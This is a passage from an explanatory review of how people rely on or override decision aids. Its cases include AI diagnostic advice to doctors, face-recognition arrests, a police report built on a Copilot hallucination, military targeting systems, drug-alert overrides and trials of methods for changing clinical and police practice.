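According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants looked at the advice, so the loss was probably even larger among the doctors who did.

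The trial shows that 20 hours of training do not make doctors immune to wrong advice. Automation bias may not explain all of the 14-point difference, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. Some doctors given flawed advice may have ignored it and scored lower because they had no other help. Adding a third group without ChatGPT would let researchers measure how much of the difference came from misleading advice and how much from the lack of correct advice.

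A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same kind of test to look for a remedy. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests, plus a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is itself a decision aid, and if all the models shared a mistake, a green light could make doctors more confident in it.

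Doctors don't always benefit from AI advice, even when nobody has tampered with it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by other researchers. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the most recent, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Because AI helped in either order, experiments in which people must answer before seeing advice may still apply to the many working aids that show their output immediately.

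AI-drafted replies to patients are a harder test of a doctor's attention than an AI diagnosis, because the doctor receives a finished text and can send it with one click. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used these drafts, and that nearly all of them needed editing. Counting edits doesn't show how carefully doctors check the drafts, because a doctor can shorten a draft and correct its tone without noticing that it recommends the wrong dose. To measure that, researchers would have to plant clinical errors in the drafts and count how many reached the patient.

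### Explanations can persuade as well as inform

Guidance often relies on explanations to keep operators in charge. For example, the American exemption for clinical software requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. CORA provided citations that doctors could review, and Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each source supported the answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

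| What the doctor should have done | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Accept correct advice | 93 of 121 did (77%) | 17 of 50 did (34%) |
| Resist wrong advice | 8 of 23 did (35%) | 23 of 25 did (92%) |

Citations were a useful guide overall, because CORA was more often right when its sources seemed to support its answer. But when the sources appeared to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had the right answer gave it up. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, or the misleading citations may have come with the hardest questions.

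The other experiments give mixed results. Explanations did not affect the Dutch officers' trust in the escape-route predictions. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. The Israeli personnel, by contrast, stopped preferring human intelligence once they had more detail. The researchers interpret this as more thoughtful evaluation, but the detail may merely have made the aid more persuasive, which could produce the same approval rates. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment has to include bad recommendations with detailed explanations and check whether people reject those recommendations.

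### Peers, blame, quotas and time

All these participants decided individually, and few had anything to lose. In the penalty model described earlier, an operator weighs the penalty for following a wrong aid against the penalty for overriding a right one. Both penalties are close to zero in most experiments, which makes judgment easier to study, but the results could reverse in a unit that punishes one mistake much more heavily than the other.

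Researchers can include blame in their experiments. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked Americans how much they blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the machine was. A real operator probably worries more about what the commander and the rest of the crew think than about public opinion. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams, which could also test the effect of procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. To test occupational culture, researchers could simply tell half the participants that respected colleagues use the aid and the other half that they ignore it. If the message changed how often people followed identical advice, loyalty to peers would be at least part of the cause.

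The volume of targets is harder to simulate in an experiment. To illustrate that volume, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of those 50 would need more than eight hours. Commanders may want still more targets. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that about two weeks into any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared list and begin demanding new targets. Under such demand, the Israeli participants might not remain reluctant to approve the strikes the aid recommends.

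The experiments also leave out fatigue and familiarity. The West Point test took a typical cadet 12 minutes, and the Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, far more than many doctors have in a clinic. About half of the advice was wrong, both for the cadets and for the doctors who received flawed recommendations. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get 500 cases right in a row will have less reason to check the next one than a participant using it for the first time.

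Months of use could also make people better at questioning an aid. The lung cancer radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' fieldwork learned how to question their tool by working with it, and a soldier may learn which kinds of image the software gets wrong. This learning depends on finding out when the aid was wrong. A radiologist may hear about a missed cancer a year later, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out.

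## Inquiries and case reports of misuse

Inquiries occasionally uncover misuse of decision aids. After a wrongful arrest or a mistaken missile launch, courts, inspectors and military boards can demand recordings and question the people involved. They can often establish who saw an aid's output, what the rules required of that person, and which check was missed.

Inquiries and case reports can't establish how often misuse happens, because they usually cover only cases in which something went wrong. Suppose detectives make 1,000 arrests after a face match, skip the required checks in 300 of them, and arrest the wrong person in six of those 300. Anyone who examines only those six will find skipped checks in every case but learn nothing about the other 294, where skipping them did no visible harm.

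### Arrests on a face match alone

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of these departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own policy.

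Nearly two-thirds is the proportion of departments, not arrests, and a department counted if it had made even one such arrest. The 23 departments had unusually good records and were willing to release them, so they may not be typical. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

Some officers looked at the two photographs, decided that the faces were the same, and counted that as confirmation, so they probably did not think they had skipped a step. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One of those arrested pleaded guilty, and the local prosecutor defended officers' use of "common sense". The prosecutor was appealing to craft knowledge, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and training does not guarantee accuracy. A trained examiner in Michigan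 picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates and later described in detail how well his features fitted. Williams was innocent, and Detroit paid him $300,000.

By January 2025 the Post knew of eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. In one case, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud, and checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake. Corroborating a match therefore protects people from errors elsewhere in the investigation as well as errors by the software.

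Investigators sometimes use face recognition matches as the guidance intends. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined face recognition with phone location data and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. But that investigation was exceptionally well resourced, and county detectives have fewer people to help them.

### From a blurred image to a jail cell

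In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St Louis, Missouri. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, studied the video, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. Months later Shute uploaded a still of one attacker to a program that searched more than 250,000 local police photographs. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the man's face in the still.

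The program's manual required high-quality images. The city's policy called the results "nonscientific" and said officers should not base any decision on them alone. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent connection to the crime scene.

Officers then showed Feldman six photographs, including Gatlin's. He said he remembered very little, narrowed the choice to two, put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to the other man. The detectives did not immediately accept his answer. When Feldman began to waver, a city detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. The detectives had brought a third officer to run the line-up impartially, as the protocol required, but the city detective intervened anyway.

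The line-up was therefore ritual compliance, and it produced the only evidence in the complaint against Gatlin. He could not pay the $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His lawyer obtained the body-camera recording of the line-up only after an officer mentioned it under questioning, although a police report had referred to it. In February 2024 a judge watched the recording and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute told the court that he did not consider these steps a reliable way to identify a suspect.

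Lack of time is a poor explanation, since the case had been open for eight months. The judge thought the detective had been "over zealous" to solve it. A detective with a badly injured victim and no other leads has a strong motive to believe the software, whatever colleagues think of it. The county police say a supervisor must review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. If a supervisor did review this case, the review did not prevent the arrest.

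### Why a line-up adds so little

Even a fair line-up would have added less evidence than it seemed to. Face recognition software searches a collection of photos for the people who most resemble the person in the image. If the culprit is not in the collection, the software may return lookalikes, and a witness who sees one of them in a line-up may well choose that person because of the same resemblance. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post.

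An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the person the software suggests is the culprit half the time, so the odds are 1 to 1. A witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60 per cent of the time. The witness would pick an innocent person who only roughly fits the description 6 per cent of the time, but would pick an innocent lookalike 48 per cent of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that the suspect is guilty depends on which kind of innocent person the software tends to find:

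rough fit: 60 ÷ 6 = 10, so the odds become 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance of guilt

lookalike: 60 ÷ 48 = 1.25, so the odds become 5 to 4, or a 56 per cent chance of guilt

When a case file records a match and then an identification, the identification largely repeats the match, though the two can look like separate evidence. Both depend on what the suspect looks like, whereas a fingerprint or a phone's location does not.

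Police in Washington, DC, followed the same steps after a shooting in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. They ran surveillance footage through Clearview, found the man in their own collection of photographs, and showed the victim a line-up. No court has decided the case yet, and police may have other evidence.

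### A fire marshal's search in New York

New York police detectives investigating an incident at a Columbia University protest in April 2024 used the fire department to get round their own department's limits on searches outside its photograph collection. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented the accused man, Zuhdi Ahmed, says the police's own systems had failed to identify him. A fire marshal then searched with Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of images, many of them from social media. According to the court decision on FindLaw, Ahmed was identified in early June and first appeared in court on 13 June.

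Investigators also gained unlawful access to driving licence records, and a witness identified Ahmed from a line-up that included a digitally altered licence photograph. A judge dismissed the charge in June 2025, mainly because prosecutors had not pursued and disclosed the relevant records in time, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*. The ruling did not decide whether Ahmed was the man in the video.

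Searching billions of faces makes the lookalike problem worse, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the culprit. The NYPD could still accurately say that it had not arrested Ahmed solely on a face match, because a line-up took place between the match and the arrest.

Detectives can also receive matches from outside the department without requesting them. A decision published by New York Courts describes another case, in which the police search failed but the Department of Homeland Security analysed the police's public flyer and reported a match. A rule about which searches police may run does not cover what a detective should do with a name supplied by another agency. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD Misuse of Facial Recognition, Legal Aid Urges Inspector General* (2025) reports that the Legal Aid Society asked the city to investigate apparent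 violations of the policy. The Ahmed case alone can't show whether detectives often ask other agencies for help.

### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, followed police advice and decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The decision caused a national controversy, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. In a report for that meeting, West Midlands Police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023.

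There was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. An MP said in a debate that the force had been considering using AI but had not authorised it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

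Two checks should have caught the error before senior officers approved the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information, but some of the report's material had not passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence also had no part in preparing the report.

Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs in December that the match had come from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in writing six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intend to mislead MPs, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticises his lack of curiosity. An organisation can't supervise a tool if its leaders don't know that staff are using it.

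The invented match first appeared in the report a week after the original ban, so it did not cause the ban. But the committee found that a police letter of 10 October, sent before the decision, contained questionable claims about Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Cooke compared the later report with Dutch police accounts and official Dutch reports.

| Police claim about Amsterdam | Dutch account |
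|---|---|
| 5,000 officers deployed | 1,200 officers deployed |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers injured | One officer with hearing loss |
| 500–600 fans tearing down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |

All these errors made the disorder sound worse, and those about the fans' conduct made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, had influenced both the police's recommendation and how strongly they presented it. The force had consulted Dutch police but apparently not forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It also gave less prominence to intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm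 themselves" before the match. Cooke found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent.

Copilot doesn't explain all of the exaggerated claims. The Dutch commanders said that when they mentioned 5,000 officers, they were talking about a match in Paris, and Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". The people writing the document were already accepting exaggerated claims from other sources when the false AI claims entered it. The Dutch officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment likewise trusted advice that agreed with their own judgment.

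Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* offers another explanation for unapproved use. Google now puts AI-generated summaries above its search results, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its browser, so staff may not always realise they are using AI. If so, a ban on AI tools is hard to follow. But this doesn't explain why nobody checked a football result, which would have taken a minute or two.

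The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating five people. In an August update, the IOPC (2026) said there was an indication that Guildford and two others, a senior officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer and will do so when the investigation ends.

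The investigation was still open in early September, when the inspectorate published its final report. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that inspectors want chief constables to introduce robust quality checks on any intelligence produced with AI. In October the IOPC was also investigating a Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

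### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong belief

People can also act against correct information from a system. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined data from the ship's combat system, Aegis, which had tracked an aircraft that climbed steadily after take-off and transmitted a civilian identification code.

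The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator had reported a military code, which investigators thought had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and fighters. Others then called out falling altitudes while Aegis was recording rising ones. Someone warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning.

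Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit the situation they expect. They did not find that the crew distrusted Aegis. The crew had been warned of a possible attack around the Independence Day holiday, and the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The large screens in front of him did not show its altitude, so he relied on other people to read it from smaller displays.

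This differs from algorithm aversion, because the crew apparently thought they were acting on the system's data. Culture may still have contributed. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, wrote after the disaster that the Vincennes already had a reputation for aggression and that some sailors called it "Robo Cruiser". But this is one officer's view, and the time pressure and poor displays could have misled a cautious crew too.

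### Patriot crews who trusted the system

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the American operators of a Patriot air defence system made the opposite mistake when they shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

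The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had an incomplete picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed if the crew had waited. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

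In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Under a heavy missile attack, that would make sense. But in this war, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, as an illustration, that the system mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile:

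41,000 ÷ 5,000 = about 8 false alarms, against 9 real attacks

Nearly half the alarms would then be false, even though the system classified 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly. Crews who had trained mostly against simulated missiles would have had little reason to expect this.

Over-reliance is therefore a doubtful description of the crews' actions, because they gave the output roughly the weight they had been trained to give it. They also had a strong incentive to fire, since waiting to check a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. Most of the remedy lay with the people who wrote the training, set the classification rules and sent a battery to war without its communications equipment.

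### Disputed accounts of Lavender

Fogarty's team had recordings of what the Vincennes's crew saw and when. No comparable public record exists for Lavender, an Israeli system that helped intelligence officers identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army relied on it although a sample check had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

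If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and a check of that kind would have missed nearly all the wrongly listed men. It would also have been very quick:

37,000 × 20 seconds = about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one officer

37,000 × 10 minutes = about 6,200 hours, or roughly three working years

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources, however, said officers had approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the underlying intelligence. If so, the haste was largely policy, as with the Patriot crews. If the army described its directives accurately, officers who spent 20 seconds on a target ignored them.

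Later reporting has not settled this. In December 2024, a Washington Post investigation described a dispute among senior Israeli officers over whether recommendations from AI systems received enough scrutiny. An Israeli intelligence official denied that machines were making the decisions and told the paper that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. Both accounts could be true, since an officer can sign off on a target in 20 seconds. The reluctance that Shandler and colleagues found in their experiment does not show what officers did in Gaza. An independent investigator would need the system's logs to resolve the question, including the time spent on each target and how many targets officers rejected.

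### An overdose that passed every check

Doctors override most drug alerts, usually without serious harm. In July 2013, serious harm followed an override at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco. The hospital investigated, and the people involved spoke to Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, who described the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

A 16-year-old patient took one 160-milligram antibiotic tablet twice a day. Because he weighed less than 40 kilograms, hospital policy required a dose based on weight, and the computer calculated 193 milligrams. A pharmacist asked the doctor to change this to 160, the size of the tablet. She typed 160, but the system was set to milligrams per kilogram:

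160 × 38.6 kilograms = 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets

The software warned her of an overdose. She dismissed the warning as another of the trivial alerts she saw every day, and so did the pharmacist. Pharmacists at the hospital received alerts on nearly half of all drug orders, and the warning for a dose almost 39 times too high looked much like the warning for a slight excess. The hospital had also chosen not to set absolute limits on doses, because some patients with rare diseases needed unusual ones.

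A robot then packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange, but she was working on an unfamiliar ward, did not want to look foolish, and knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order. She scanned the barcode, and the computer confirmed the dose, though it could check only that the tablets matched the order, not whether the order made sense. The boy took all the tablets and had a seizure several hours later, but recovered.

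The doctor and the pharmacist had ignored a correct alert, probably because they had seen too many false alarms. The nurse had relied on a confirmation that could not have detected the mistake. Her error had more to do with the ward's social rules, since she had noticed the problem but found it easier to trust the scanner than to question her colleagues. General hostility to computers does not explain either error.

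## Trials of methods for changing practice

Hospitals have tried leaflets, workshops, performance figures and computer prompts to change habits such as routinely dismissing alerts, and researchers have tested these methods in hundreds of randomised trials. Police and armed forces have run far fewer trials. Most methods bring a small but real improvement, and few researchers have followed staff long enough to find out whether it lasts.

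### From 60 patients in 100 to 66

Reviewers usually report the absolute improvement in compliance, which is the rise in the share of cases where staff do what the guidance recommends. Suppose doctors give a recommended drug to 60 of every 100 eligible patients, and to 66 after a training course:

66 − 60 = 6 percentage points

The same change, from 60 to 66 per cent, can sound larger when expressed in relative terms. Prescriptions have risen by 10 per cent (6 ÷ 60), omissions have fallen by 15 per cent (6 ÷ 40), and the odds of a prescription are 1.29 times what they were (66/34 divided by 60/40). If doctors who did not take the course also improved, from 60 to 63 per cent, the effect of the course measured in a trial would be only 3 percentage points.

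Patients' health improves much less than clinicians' practice does. If a drug prevents a heart attack in one of every 20 people who take it, six more prescriptions per 100 eligible patients prevent only 0.3 heart attacks, a difference that few trials are large enough to detect.

### Leaflets, workshops, respected colleagues and prompts

Cochrane, a research network, has reviewed most of the common methods. *Printed educational materials* (Giguère and colleagues, 2020) found a median improvement of 4 points when health professionals received printed guidance. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund and colleagues, 2021) reviewed courses. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren and colleagues, 2019) covered 24 trials that recruited people whom colleagues already asked for advice. Many of the trials combined this with other methods.

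Audit and feedback means measuring how well staff follow a standard and telling them the result. The 2025 update of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised trials, most of them with doctors. The largest recent review of computerised prompts is *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020).

| Method | Absolute improvement in compliance |
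|---|---|
| Printed guidance | 4 points (median) |
| Courses and workshops | 6.8 points (average) |
| Local opinion leaders | 10.8 points (median) |
| Audit and feedback | 6.2 points (average), 2.7 points (median) |
| Computerised prompts | 5.8 points (average) |

The table shows that none of these methods typically turns poor compliance into good compliance. It isn't evidence that respected colleagues achieve more than workshops, because the trials behind each row had different starting points and combined the methods differently.

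The two figures for audit and feedback differ because its effects vary widely. At least a quarter of the results showed no gain, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. Feedback had larger effects when staff had more room to improve, received their own figures rather than their team's, and got a plan for doing better. Involving a respected colleague whom they knew also helped. Comparing staff with top performers, but not with the average, was associated with larger gains. Most of these patterns come from comparing one trial with another, so they are less certain than the overall effect.

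Prompts have done less for patients' outcomes than for clinicians' compliance. In an editorial on the review by Kwan and colleagues, Sarkar notes that 30 of the 122 trials measured clinical outcomes and together showed no significant improvement. Low use is one likely reason. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) estimated average uptake at 34 per cent.

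### Patrol data in Dallas

A police trial in Dallas, Texas, showed that feedback can only change what its recipients control. *The Dallas patrol management experiment* (2015) randomly divided 232 police beats into two groups. For 13 weeks, only commanders in one group received vehicle-tracker data on how long patrol cars had spent in their beats and in the crime hot spots within them.

Commanders who had the data asked for much more patrol time across their beats but did not get it. Cars went wherever dispatchers sent them, often to calls in other parts of the district. Cars did spend more time at the hot spots, and crime there was about 20 per cent lower relative to the comparison hot spots. Officers spent only a small share of their free time at hot spots, which may be why crime did not fall across whole beats.

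The hot spot result is weaker evidence because the researchers randomised beats, not hot spots. It is also odd that patrol time rose at the hot spots even though commanders had not asked for more. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, classes the Dallas programme as "Ineffective". That rating is fair for whole beats, but a police chief who only wanted more patrols at hot spots could reasonably be more hopeful.

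### Training officers to treat people fairly

Patrol officers have more control over how they speak to people than over where dispatchers send them. *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) tested an intensive course in procedural justice, which means letting people have their say, explaining decisions and treating everyone with respect. The researchers randomly assigned 120 hot spots in three American cities to officers who had taken the course or to officers who had not. Observers recorded how the officers treated people, so the trial did not depend on the officers' own accounts.

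Trained officers behaved more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other hot spots. Residents were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but their views of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly.

These results count against the idea that police culture makes officers untrainable. But only 28 officers took part, and they may have behaved better because observers were present. The trial also doesn't show what happens when trained officers return to a shift whose sergeant and colleagues never took the course, or to a force that judges them by their arrests.

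### Trauma therapy in military clinics

American military and veterans' clinics have spent years training therapists to treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with methods that trials support, such as prolonged exposure, in which patients gradually face the memories and situations they fear. The Department of Veterans Affairs began national training in 2007. In 2015, only 8.5 per cent of veterans in psychotherapy for PTSD had at least one session recorded on the template for one of these methods, though some therapists may have used one without the template.

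In military clinics, more than 70 per cent of mental health staff reported training in a proven therapy, but fewer than half of the service members diagnosed with PTSD started one. Rosen, Peterson and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether clinics needed more than training (*Tailored strategies to increase the use of an evidence-based psychotherapy*). Their programme, TACTICS, gave each site a local champion and an outside coach. The team interviewed staff about what stood in the way of using the therapy, wrote a plan for each site, and held weekly coaching calls for 20 weeks.

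The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the programme but chance decides when. Eight sites trained their therapists, then started TACTICS in three groups:

| Sites | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | Training | TACTICS | TACTICS | TACTICS | Follow-up |
| Middle group | Training | Training | TACTICS | TACTICS | Follow-up |
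| Late group | Training | Training | Training | TACTICS | Follow-up |

In steps 2 and 3, researchers can compare sites that have started the programme with sites that have not, and each site with its own past. This suits a study with few sites and few coaches. But the programme spreads to more sites over time, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the programme. Researchers have to estimate the general trend and remove it, and from step 4 onwards there are no untreated sites from which to estimate it.

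Adjusting for the trend over time mattered a great deal because the pandemic began during step 2. According to software that analysed therapists' notes, prolonged exposure was used in 11.3 per cent of PTSD sessions before the study, 11.1 per cent after training and 12.9 per cent during TACTICS. After removing the trend, Rosen and colleagues estimated that TACTICS raised the odds of using the therapy by a factor of 1.52. If nothing else had changed, that would have raised use from 11 per cent of sessions to roughly 16 per cent, but use fell steeply in the final step. Patients' symptoms improved no more during TACTICS than during training alone.

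The software's errors add some doubt. In a test on 200 notes, it wrongly detected the therapy in about 15 per cent of the sessions without it. Its error rate on such sessions must have been lower in the trial, where it flagged less than that share of all sessions, but errors could still account for a good part of such small percentages.

The main obstacle was time. Prolonged exposure sessions take 90 minutes, but the clinics scheduled 60-minute appointments. The supply of psychotherapy fell from about 2.5 appointments per patient per quarter to 1.7, and the use of prolonged exposure fell almost exactly in parallel. That match is based on only six periods, and the researchers looked for it after seeing the decline, but it fits what staff had told them.

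Some therapists believe that exposure harms patients, so beliefs played a part. But attendance at follow-up consultation, where therapists discuss their cases with an expert, suggests that workload mattered more. Foa, McLean and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of a prolonged exposure workshop with and without consultation*, had already tested this consultation in the military health system, and Rosen and colleagues cite evidence that it improves patients' results. Therapists who attended completed an average of 19 and 16 sessions at two sites that set aside time for it, and about 2 and 4 at two others. The sites chose whether to set aside time, so keener managers could explain part of the gap.

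### How AI Consult interrupted clinicians in Nairobi

The fullest attempt to get clinicians to act on advice from a language model took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. The officers used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

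*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned version, AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red message marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it alone.

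Penda had considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about minor gaps in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", in which the final check still found a serious concern. In the first weeks, this share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Clinicians who had the tool were not reliably seeing its alerts or were disregarding them.

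In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected clinicians at each clinic became champions and coached their colleagues. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate, told clinicians how they ranked among their peers, and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. The clinicians with the worst rates improved at first, but their rates rose again towards the end.

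Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 visits and looked for errors:

| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, March and April | Fewer errors per 100 visits, March and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7.2 |

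The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to rule out chance. The larger reductions that followed support Penda's view that champions, measurement and praise made a difference. But Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the alerts, adjusted the thresholds and coached clinicians to write their notes before the patient left the room. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from each other or from the effect of practice with the tool. A further trial could give every clinician the same working software and provide champions and rankings to only half of them.

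OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Several OpenAI staff were co-authors, as were Penda employees. Clinicians with AI Consult spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 for those without it. Their patients were slightly less likely to say later that they felt no better (3.8 per cent against 4.3), but the difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

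### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, a larger team began a trial designed to measure patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

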